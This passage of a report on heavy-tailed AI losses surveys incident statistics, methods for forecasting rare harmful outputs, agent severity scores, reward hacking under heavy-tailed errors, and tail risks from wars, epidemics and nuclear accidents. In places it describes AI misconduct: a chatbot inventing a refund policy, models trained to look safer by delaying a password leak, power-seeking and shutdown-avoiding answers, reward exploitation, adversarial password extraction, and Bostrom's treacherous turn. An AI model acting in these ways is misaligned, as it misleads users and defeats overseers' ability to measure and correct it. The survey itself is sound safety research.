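| Air Canada's payment to a passenger after its chatbot invented a refund policy | about 800 Canadian dollars | Direct | Tribunal award |

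The largest loss is more than two million times the smallest and makes up about 97 per cent of the total. An estimate of alpha from these seven losses would be very low but meaningless, because the table contains well-known cases picked to show the range.

The spread depends heavily on what counts as a loss from AI. Anthropic owes its settlement because people at the company obtained books from pirate sites, and the judge held that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use. Excluding the settlement, the largest loss is $25 million. Of the losses that an AI system caused directly, a court or tribunal has confirmed only Air Canada's, which was $800.

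Older software has done far more damage than that on its own. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. The program used no machine learning, but an AI agent with the same permissions could make the same kind of error.

Deaths are missing from the table because they have no agreed dollar value. Trout and colleagues expect that wrongful-death suits against chatbot developers could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, partly because the defendants are rich. If so, settlement amounts will depend partly on the developer's wealth, and a small firm would pay less for the same death. Insurers' claims data will also omit some payments. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) notes that Anthropic is reportedly paying part of its settlement from its own funds, and that insurers lack reliable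 AI incident data for predicting losses.

### Incidents per unit of use

Road safety statistics divide deaths by miles driven. Trout and colleagues tried to build an equivalent for the most advanced AI models, and their estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent from 2023 to 2025 comes from this exercise. They averaged four measures of incidents:

- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative AI,
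- lawsuits over generative AI,
- OpenAI's published figures on harmful content that it removed or reported,
- Anthropic's published figures on banned accounts and reported content.

The usage index averages the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, the number of ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models processed, and business spending on access to models, which counts twice. Over two years, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold.

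The fall in the ratio does not depend on any single source. When Trout and colleagues leave out one measure at a time, the 2025 ratio is between 11 and 31 per cent of its 2023 level. When they leave out two at a time, the ratio falls in 44 of the 45 variations. The exception relies only on the two companies' own disclosures, which are incomplete for 2023.

The size of the fall is much less certain than its direction. The only comparison within a single company is between OpenAI's moderation figures and ChatGPT messages. From 2024 to 2025 the moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12 per cent, compared with an average of 56 per cent a year for the combined index. The true improvement may be larger than 12 per cent, because OpenAI's figures also rise when it gets better at finding violations. At the other extreme, the ratio of public incidents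 to business spending fell by 91 per cent in two years, mainly because spending grew 25-fold.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that they have only three annual data points and that the incident index mixes actual harm, prevented harm and unproven allegations. They suspect that a growing share of incidents goes unreported as AI becomes routine, which would make the real decline smaller than the measured one. They also state that the ratio cannot be used to infer anything about the distribution of losses.

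Their claim that the worst incidents are getting worse rests on a handful of cases, and a rising maximum is weak evidence of a changing tail when the number of incidents is growing. If the distribution of severity stayed the same while the MIT team's yearly counts rose from 179 to 307 to 453, the worst incident of the three years would have a 48 per cent chance of occurring in 2025. The chance that each year's worst incident exceeded the previous year's would be about 30 per cent. Both figures hold for any distribution of losses, thin-tailed or fat-tailed.

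Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, carried out the analysis. Both conclusions suit its insurance business, because a falling incident rate makes AI easier to insure and larger worst cases give customers a reason to buy cover. The report's other contributors include staff of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though according to the report, contributing does not imply agreement with every claim. Romanosky, who co-wrote the RAND study, also contributed, so the two reports are not fully independent.

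If both trends are real, they could cancel out. The expected loss per unit of use is the number of incidents per unit multiplied by the average loss per incident, so it stays the same if incidents per unit fall by 80 per cent and the average loss rises fivefold. Under a power law with a fixed minimum loss, the average rises fivefold if alpha drops from 2 to 1.11. The index contains no loss amounts, so it would show the same 80 per cent improvement whether or not alpha had dropped.

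## Measuring rare failures inside AI models

Testing a model directly avoids the reporting biases of incident records, because the tester knows how many trials went well. But a typical safety test uses hundreds or thousands of prompts (the texts users send to a model), while the most popular models receive billions a day. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a model that fails on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding a failure, but ten billion prompts from users would produce about a hundred failures.

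### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. Most of them work at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models. Their method relies on the randomness of a model's answers. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses may still produce a harmful answer occasionally, so a test without a single failure can show how close each prompt came to causing one. The method has five steps:

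1. Draw the test prompts from the same source as the prompts expected in deployment.
2. For each prompt, measure the probability p that the model shows the bad behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to ln P(score > s) as a function of s.
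5. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in n exceeds, where n is the number of prompts in deployment, and convert it back into a probability.

For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has a p of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1 in 10,000. The logarithm of p has shrunk in magnitude by a third, and on the straight line it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have a p of about 1 in 460, the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60, and the worst of a million about 1 in 15.

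Jones and colleagues call this pattern a power law, but it relates the logarithm of the highest probability to the number of prompts and is not a power-law distribution of losses. A probability cannot have a fat tail because it cannot exceed 1. The line assumes the scores have an exponential tail, which corresponds to a xi of zero in the generalised Pareto method.

In their main test, which concerned misuse, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the results for much larger sets. They compared the method, which is fitted to the ten worst test prompts, with a lognormal baseline fitted to all of them. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too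 low.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Lognormal baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest probability of a harmful answer for any one prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline did worse because the ordinary prompts determine most of its shape. Its forecasts of the highest probability were also too low 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the line. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

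About 72 per cent of the line's forecasts of the highest probability were within one order of magnitude of the truth. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by more than three on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 per cent were within one order of magnitude.

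These results use the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for the keyword anywhere in them. In three quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would elicit the keyword more than half the time.

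They also tested for misaligned behaviour, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, by giving a model 100,000 sets of background instructions and asking it multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. When no set of instructions in the test had made the model prefer the bad answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18 and the advantage shrank. A model may also act differently with real tools than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

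The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Going from a thousand test prompts to a billion would be an increase of a million times. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue at that scale, but checking it would be too expensive. They also assume that users in deployment send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, although attackers adapt.

### Borrowing failures from an unsafe version

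The method needs an accurate p for each prompt, and sampling enough answers to measure a small p takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how rare harmful answers can be. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent of the requests. For the other models, the share rose to between 18 and 99.5 per cent.

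Angell and colleagues avoid so much sampling by altering the model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, then correcting for the alteration. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the altered model's, a technique known as importance sampling. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model was a thousand times less likely to give each of them. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is then 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would include no harmful answers about 95 per cent of the time.

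The corrected estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights. It also relies on another AI model to classify answers as harmful, so that model's mistakes affect the estimate. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a related approach, but according to Angell and colleagues, its experiments concern the readability of text from a small story-writing model, not safety failures.

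A precise estimate of a model's failure rate on one prompt can be a poor guide to its failure rate on another. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the chance that Phi-4 would comply from about 1 in a million to 19 per cent. A test that uses only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the risk.

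The researchers used estimates from 30 per cent of the 7,725 reworded prompts to forecast the worst case among the other 70 per cent. The forecasts were close, but the unseen set was only about twice as large as the test set. A random split of this kind also puts rewordings of nearly every request in both sets, so the result does not show how well the method would handle a new kind of request.

### Why the forecasts can be too low

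Schwarzer and Niekum tested the line on prompts that users had sent to chatbots and others had marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, the forecast of the highest score was too low. In one example, chosen because its error was large, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

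They trace the error to three sources:

- **Noise in the highest test scores.** A few chance results determine the line, and with ten scores this tends to make the forecast too high. That may be why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were more often too high than too low.
- **A curved tail.** If the scores have a heavier tail than an exponential, the true values rise above the line as the number of prompts grows. With a lighter tail they fall below it.
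- **Rare kinds of prompt that the test lacks.** The line then describes only the common kinds, however well it fits them.

The third error is easy to make. In one of their experiments, a model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32 per cent of the prompts are adversarial ones optimised to extract it. A test of 44 prompts has an 87 per cent chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one. Jones and colleagues were less exposed to this error because they generated all their prompts on a topic from a single instruction, so their tests and deployments contained much the same kinds of prompt.

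Schwarzer and Niekum change the model itself, because a better forecasting formula would not help if a model's behaviour on common prompts carries no information about its behaviour on rare ones. During training they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, measure the error of the forecast, and adjust the model to reduce it. Without a safeguard, this can make the model easier to forecast by making it worse. In one run the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore uses only corrections that would lower a prompt's risk.

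This training cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password game and 14-fold in a simulated grid where an agent has to avoid traps, so the typical error shrank by factors of about 8 and 4. Ordinary training to reduce risk cut the squared error less than 6-fold in the password game but 15-fold in the grid. The special training had no clear advantage in the grid until the researchers also applied a simple correction to the forecasts. With the correction, it cut the squared error there 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for ordinary training.

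The real toxic prompts were harder, and the first attempts at training ruined the models' replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error about 3-fold and improved results on 33 of 40 sets of prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on artificial tasks. They warn that a model can learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked 8,064 longer replies per model and found that the original model leaked the password in 388 of them, while the trained models leaked it in none.

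### From a hundred failures to the largest loss

All these methods estimate how probable a failure is, not how much harm it causes. A harmful answer may have no effect if nobody acts on it, and a forecast gives the same weight to an insult as to an error that empties a bank account.

The hypothetical model that fails on one prompt in 10^8 would fail about 100 times over 10^10 prompts. If each failure causes a separate loss and the losses follow a power law, then by Newman's rule of thumb, the largest would be about 100^(1/alpha) times the minimum. The table compares the largest loss for an alpha of 2 and an alpha of 0.74, with a minimum loss of $10,000. Henderson and colleagues estimated the 0.74 for the number of victims in cyber events, and the table uses it as if it applied to losses.

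| | Alpha of 2 | Alpha of 0.74 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest of 100 losses, relative to the minimum | 10 times | 500 times |
| Largest loss in dollars | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Largest loss as a share of the total | about 5% | about a third |
| Growth of the largest loss if failures are ten times as common | 3-fold | 22-fold |

Both columns have the same failure probability, so even a perfect forecast of it could not distinguish them. A failure rate forecast that is ten times too low would understate the largest loss by the factors in the last row.

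The calculation also assumes that the hundred failures have separate causes. If a hundred people used the same harmful prompt after it circulated online, the failures would form a single event, and their number would count toward its severity instead of its frequency.

### Severity scores for agent runs

Some researchers rate how serious failures are, especially for agents that can change data or spend money. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and on simulated customer service for an airline. In the airline tasks, an AI judge looked for broken rules, such as an unauthorised change to a booking or a refund of the wrong amount, and rated each violation as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The safety score is one minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average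 weight of a violation.

These weights cannot reveal a fat tail, because the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4 per cent of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1 per cent. If a low-severity violation costs $10 and a high-severity one costs $1 million, the first agent causes $40 of damage per 100 tasks and the second causes $1 million.

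Rabanser and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They call safety violations a tail phenomenon and leave them out of the overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1 per cent. The newest models broke the rules less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. But each model attempted the airline test's 26 tasks only five times under standard conditions, so a disaster that happens once in 1,000 attempts would have about a 12 per cent chance of appearing in a model's 130 attempts.

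*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* assigns dollar amounts to agents' actions. It scores each action in a task's log for irreversibility, from 0 for reading a file to 1 for a permanent deletion. It then multiplies this score by a rating that combines the action's scope and timing, the agent's uncertainty, and how clearly the agent caused the result. A formula converts the scores for the whole task into a probability of failure, and fixed rules set the loss if the failure happens.

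In one worked example, a coding agent updates a live customer database without a trial run. Its other nine actions are nearly harmless, but the update raises the estimated probability of failure from about 6 to 23 per cent. With a final probability of 22.1 per cent and an assumed loss of $29,200, the expected loss is $6,453. The log provides evidence only for the probability, so if the database were worth ten times as much, the expected loss would be ten times as large with the same log.

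The dollar amounts come from assumed customers, whose exposed assets average $2,000 if they only look things up and $250,000 if they carry out financial operations. Thirty-one public cases set the general scale. The study's most striking result, a fall in the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569, comes from a simulated portfolio and measures the gap between prices and the simulation's own average losses. The simulation calculates the average loss with the formula for a lognormal distribution, so the study assumed the shape of the tail. Under a power law with an alpha below 1, the average would be infinite unless the insurance policy had a limit.

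Expert reviewers accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but according to the study, this does not confirm the size of the losses. The reviewers fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in 54 per cent of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. The comparisons between pricing methods may still hold if the dollar amounts are wrong, according to the study, but they do not measure severity.

### Heavy-tailed errors in training

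Heavy tails can also appear during training. Developers often train a model on a reward that estimates how much people would like each answer. Because the estimate contains errors, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, because some models then get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. If the errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty allows the best models to become as useful as desired.

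As a simplified example, suppose reward errors follow a power law with an alpha of 2 and a minimum of 1. One answer in 10^12 then has an error above a million. If training raises the share of such answers to 1 in 1,000, the average reward rises by at least 1,000, but the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.02. The other answers are the same as before, so the model is hardly more useful. With exponential errors averaging 1, an error of a million is so unlikely that the same shift would produce a KL divergence of about 1,000, as large as the gain in reward.

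Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, so the result was a warning about future rewards. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also supports the KL penalty, finding that training with a standard reward model works much better with the penalty than without it.

Deliberate exploitation can create the heavy tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tests the penalty while an attack searches for text strings that the reward model overrates. Under the KL penalty, the reward used in training kept rising, while the "gold" reward, which represents true quality, rose at first and then fell. Under a Rényi penalty, which weighs large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily, the gold reward mostly rose and then leveled off. In the simplified calculation,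 a Rényi penalty of order 2 would be about 14, compared with 0.02 for the KL penalty. That is still far below the gain of 1,000, so developers would also have to give the penalty more weight.

Heavy-tailed reward errors do not imply heavy-tailed harms, because a model could exploit an enormous reward error by producing meaningless text that harms nobody. The result bears on how often a trained model fails, but it doesn't measure how much harm each failure causes.

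Some training methods avoid heavy-tailed reward errors by limiting the reward. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason, drops the KL penalty and gives +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. The error in such a reward cannot exceed 2, so it has no heavy tail, although a model may still learn to pass the check without solving the problem properly.

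## Whether the largest harms follow the same curve as the small ones

A tail exponent estimated from moderate losses applies to catastrophes only if the same process produces both. Henderson and colleagues assumed that it does when they extended their curve from a $2 billion cyber event to a $200 billion one. The records of wars, epidemics, terrorist attacks and nuclear accidents are long enough to check this assumption at least roughly.

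### An unobserved ceiling sets the mean

No event can destroy more than all wealth or kill more than everyone alive, so the mean loss is always finite. But if the tail exponent alpha is below 1, the mean depends on that maximum, and usually nobody has observed a loss anywhere near it.

If losses start at $1 million and follow a power law with an alpha of 0.7, the median loss is $2.7 million. The table shows the mean loss for a ceiling of $100 billion and for one of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The mean depends on the ceiling and, much less, on how the analyst treats losses that the power law would place above it.

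| Treatment of losses above the ceiling | Mean, $100 billion ceiling | Mean, $100 trillion ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They count as losses equal to the ceiling | $103 million | $835 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation thins the tail near the ceiling | $92 million | $749 million |
| They cannot happen, and all smaller losses become slightly likelier | $71 million | $584 million |

In the first row, the mean is L + L^alpha × (H^(1 − alpha) − L^(1 − alpha))/(1 − alpha), where L is the minimum loss and H is the ceiling. For large H, the mean grows as H^0.3 in this example, so raising the ceiling a thousandfold makes the mean about eight times larger.

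A record of losses does little to show which of the two ceilings is right. The largest of 1,000 such losses is typically about $19 billion, and even with the higher ceiling, 73 per cent of records of 1,000 losses contain none above $100 billion. When alpha is well above 1, a ceiling hardly changes the mean. With an alpha of 1.5, the mean is $3 million without a ceiling and $2.99 million with a ceiling of $100 billion.

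Nuclear accidents are a real example. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) valued 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 in dollars, counting each death as $6 million. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the total. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, they expect average losses of about $1.5 billion a year worldwide. If the ceiling is ten times higher, they expect $5.5 billion, although their formula gives about $4 billion for their tail exponent of 0.55. They see no sign of a ceiling in the data, and note that an accident that made New York or Zurich uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars.

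### Wars and epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb's transformation, which they also applied to bank losses, stretches the scale so that the ceiling moves to infinity. If the ceiling is the world population, a war that kills 1 per cent of people still counts as about 1 per cent, one that kills half counts as 69 per cent, and one that kills 90 per cent counts as 230 per cent.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* applies the method to 565 conflicts over two thousand years. Cirillo and Taleb scale the victims of each conflict to today's population, so that conflicts from different eras are compared by the share of people they killed. Above 145,000 scaled victims, alpha is 0.63, with a 95 per cent range of 0.54 to 0.74. The average conflict above that threshold has 36.9 million victims according to the fitted curve and 17.7 million in the sample. Raising the ceiling from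 7.2 billion to 9 billion people raises the fitted average only to 40.4 million. The ceiling is easier to set for deaths than for monetary losses because the world population is known.

The exponent, alpha, is fairly robust. Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to a tenth of the large conflicts, repeated this 100,000 times, and found that alpha stayed below 1 in more than 99 per cent of cases. It is also close to the 0.7 that Clauset and colleagues estimated for the wars of 1816 to 1980, using battle deaths relative to the population of the countries at war. Because Clauset and colleagues could not rule out a lognormal distribution, the agreement supports the exponent more than the power law.

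The evidence for epidemics is weaker. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* covers 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, of which 25 killed more than 200,000. For these 25, the estimated xi is 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. This corresponds to an alpha of 0.62, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.38 to 1.7, so the data do not exclude a finite mean.

Cirillo and Taleb probably underestimate the true average death toll of epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people. They put it at 20.1 million, against a sample average of 13.9 million, but their formula gives about 57 million with the parameters they publish for this part of the tail. The same formula gives about 20 million for all epidemics, including the small ones, so they seem to have compared an average for all epidemics with a sample average for large ones. If so, the average for all epidemics is about four times the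 sample average of 4.9 million, instead of the 1.4 times they report.

In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Corral (2020) disputes that epidemic deaths follow a power law. He fitted a lognormal to the same 72 epidemics and found a good fit (p = 0.95). He then repeated Cirillo and Taleb's checks on 72 artificial epidemics drawn from that lognormal. One check divides the largest event by the sum of all events, a ratio that shrinks to zero in a long enough record if the mean is finite. The ratio didn't shrink in the artificial data either, even though the lognormal has a finite mean, because 72 events are too few. Corral also found that the estimate of alpha rises with the threshold, as it does for lognormal data. The lognormal fits significantly better than the power law unless the analyst uses only the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths.

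Corral's objection is sound, but it changes the average less than one might expect. His lognormal is extremely spread out (σ = 3.58), and 56 per cent of its mean comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. Counting each of those as 7.7 billion deaths, the world population in 2020, gives a mean of about 14 million, compared with about 20 million for the power law with the transformation. Both are far above the sample average, and the choice of curve matters less than how far both curves extend beyond the data.

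### The attacks of 11 September 2001

The attacks in New York killed 2,749 people by the count that Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used. The next deadliest attack in their database, a set of truck bombings in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500. They asked whether an attack that large was surprising, given the other 13,273 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007:

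1. Remove the 2001 attack from the data, so that it cannot influence the curve.
2. Draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the remaining attacks, allowing repeats.
3. Fit a tail to the new dataset and calculate the chance that at least one attack reaches 2,749 deaths.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and average the results.

For attacks with at least 10 deaths, alpha is 1.4. Clauset and Woodard also fitted two thinner-tailed curves, the lognormal and the stretched exponential.

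| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90 per cent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power law, attacks with 10 or more deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, threshold chosen anew each time | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

"Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events" concludes that the September 11 attacks were not an outlier, because every estimate of the chance of an event that large is above the 1 per cent at which the paper would call it unlikely. A second database gave 53 per cent. Support is weakest when the data cover only economically developed countries, where the chance is 3 per cent if the fit can include small attacks and 23 per cent if it starts at 10 deaths.

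Passing this test is not very strong evidence that large and small attacks come from the same process. With an alpha of 1.4 and 994 attacks that killed at least 10 people, the chance of seeing at least one attack of a given size falls below 1 per cent only above about 37,000 deaths. A different process could produce attacks ten times as deadly as the one in 2001, and the test would not detect the first of them.

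Fitting a curve to past attacks leaves the future risk very uncertain. The chance of another attack of this size in 2012–2021 ranged from 4 to 94 per cent, depending on the curve and the assumed number of attacks per year. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013) accepts that the attack was not an outlier but points to this range. White (2013), in another *Discussion* of the same paper, doubts that history alone can predict rare events. Paddock (2013) reports in the journal's *Editorial* that other commentators questioned whether attacks are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Clauset and Woodard concede that the distribution cannot stay the same over very long periods, since technology and politics change. This objection is stronger for AI because the systems change every few months.

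### Nuclear accidents and dragon kings

The physicist Didier Sornette uses the term "dragon king" for an extreme event that does not belong to the same distribution as smaller events of the same kind. It typically arises when some mechanism amplifies an event only after it has passed a certain size. A dragon king is worse than the fitted curve predicts, even if the curve already has a fat tail.

Wheatley and colleagues looked for dragon kings in the amounts of radiation that nuclear accidents released, using a scale on which each step means ten times as much radiation. Accidents between levels 2 and 5 follow a power law. The four above level 5 (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym, a Soviet accident of 1957) all lie between 7 and 8.

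The curve fitted to the smaller accidents predicts that about five of the 15 accidents above level 3.5 would exceed level 5, close to the four that did. However, all four also exceeded level 7. Under the fitted curve, an accident above level 5 has a 24 per cent chance of exceeding level 7, so the chance that all four would is about 1 in 300. This figure overstates the evidence, since someone noticed the gap between levels 5 and 7 before calculating it. Wheatley and colleagues found that adding a cluster of large accidents to the curve improved the fit, with a p-value of 0.04, which is suggestive evidence from 15 accidents.

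The evidence is weaker when accidents are measured in dollars. The three costliest accidents since 1980 exceed the fitted curve, but with a p-value of about 0.1, and Wheatley and colleagues keep the power law for costs. Three Mile Island and Kyshtym cost less than the large amounts of radiation they released would suggest. An event can therefore be a dragon king when measured in one unit and an ordinary large event in another.

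The cost curve also changed over time. Among accidents that cost at least $20 million, the median fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail became fatter, changing from an exponential decline to a power law with an alpha of 0.5 to 0.6. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 suppressed moderate accidents without preventing the extreme ones, as one would expect from Carlson and Doyle's optimised forests. Fuller reporting of small accidents may explain part of the change. If AI developers fix common failures in the same way, a curve fitted to this year's incidents may be a poor guide to the worst event of the next decade.

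Tests for dragon kings are easy to get wrong. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) describes two errors. Several outliers can mask one another, because each makes the others look less extreme. One enormous outlier can also make ordinary events look like outliers if the analyst tests them together. The results depend heavily on the curve the analyst assumes for the other events, because a tail that is too fat hides outliers and one that is too thin makes many large events look unusual.

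Researchers disagree on whether the largest epidemics follow the same curve as the smaller ones. Wheatley and Sornette detect significant outliers among epidemics, while Cirillo and Taleb fit a single power law to them and Corral fits a single lognormal.

### Losses from crossing a threshold

Some researchers expect AI systems to change abruptly once a quantity such as computing power passes a critical level. Perrier's *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events* models losses based on this idea. A control parameter c, which might represent computing power or the intensity of attacks on the system, varies at random. While c is below a critical value c₀, the system stays in a safe state and causes no loss. Above c₀, it moves to a new state x, and the loss is Y = x^p.

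According to Perrier's theorem, P(Y > y) equals P(c ≥ c₀ + η(y)), where η(y) is an offset that shrinks to zero as the loss y grows. If this were right, the chance of an enormous loss would be almost the same as the chance that c reaches the threshold c₀. A developer who kept c safely below c₀ would then have a good estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

The proof assumes that x grows without limit as c approaches c₀ from above. But in the paper's main example, a fold (a standard type of sudden change), x is proportional to √(c − c₀), which shrinks to zero at the threshold. In that example, a system that has barely crossed the threshold causes almost no loss, and a large loss requires c to be far beyond it. The offset given by the paper's formula for the fold also grows with y, which contradicts the theorem. Finally, the fold equation has a stable state only above the threshold, but the model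 requires a safe state below it.

The theorem's inequality should also be reversed in the case where x does grow without limit. Suppose x = (c − c₀)^(−m). The largest losses then come from values of c just above the threshold, c₀. A loss exceeds y when c − c₀ is between zero and y^(−1/(mp)). If c has a probability density of f near the threshold, the chance of this is about f × y^(−1/(mp)), a power law with an alpha of 1/(mp). When m is 1/2 and p is 2, alpha is 1. Chen and Wang give an example with the same alpha, which is one divided by a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

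If the loss instead starts at zero and grows with the distance past the threshold, it inherits its tail from c:

- If c has an exponential tail and mp is 1, the losses are exponential.
- If c has an exponential tail and mp is 2, the losses are heavy-tailed but do not follow a power law.
- If c follows a power law with exponent a, the losses have an alpha of a/(mp).

A system might also jump by a fixed amount, so that every crossing causes about the same loss. The next table compares these possibilities, assuming that 1 deployment in 100 crosses the threshold and that the distance past it is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

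| Loss after crossing | Shape of the tail | Chance of a loss above 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 divided by the distance past the threshold | Power law, alpha 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Equal to the distance past the threshold | No tail, since no loss exceeds 1 | 0 |
| Always 5,000 | A cluster at one size | 1 in 100 |

The last row is the only one with the result Perrier wanted, in which the chance of a huge loss equals the chance of crossing the threshold. It also looks most like the cluster of nuclear accidents. The advice to keep the parameter away from the threshold is still sensible, since no loss occurs below it in any of the three cases. But Perrier acknowledges that what the parameter would represent in a real AI system is an open question, and the paper contains no data. A threshold could therefore produce a fat tail, a thin tail or a dragon king, and the mathematics alone does not show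 which is most likely.

### Human extinction as a tail event or a separate outcome

For human lives, the ceiling is extinction. A curve fitted to past events can give extinction almost any probability, depending on how the analyst treats that ceiling. If every epidemic that the curve places above the world population counts as extinction, Cirillo and Taleb's fit for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people gives a probability of about 1 in 300 per epidemic. Under the transformation, the probability is exactly zero, because the stretched scale reaches infinity only when everybody dies. Yet the transformed curve still gives a 1 in 510 chance that such an epidemic kills more than 90 per cent of people, and Corral's lognormal gives 1 in 950. These figures extrapolate to about 50 times the toll of the deadliest epidemic on record, which killed about 137 million people, and they don't account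 for what pathogens can do biologically.

Some writers nevertheless treat extinction as the far end of the same curve. In their study of violent conflicts, Cirillo and Taleb insist on an upper limit because, they argue, an infinite mean would make annihilation "just a matter of time". Any curve without an upper limit has this consequence, even one with a finite mean such as the lognormal, though it may take much longer. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), which Taleb co-wrote, calls pandemics an existential risk because their alpha is below 1.

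Neither work is about AI, but the argument carries over if extinction caused by AI would be a larger version of events that already happen, such as an attack that spreads further or a failure that more systems share. Records of past losses would then help in estimating the risk of extinction. There would also be many smaller disasters as warnings. In the fitted curve for epidemics, about 100 events kill more than 10 million people for every one that kills over 90 per cent of humanity. Anything that made moderate disasters rarer without fattening the tail would also lower the risk of extinction.

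The opposing view is that extinction would come from a different process than ordinary accidents do. In the most discussed scenario, an AI system whose goals conflict with human interests behaves well while people can still correct it and acts against them once they cannot. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Harms from such a system would not grow gradually, and the record beforehand might even look better than usual. The right model would then be a curve for ordinary losses plus a separate probability, q, that everyone dies.

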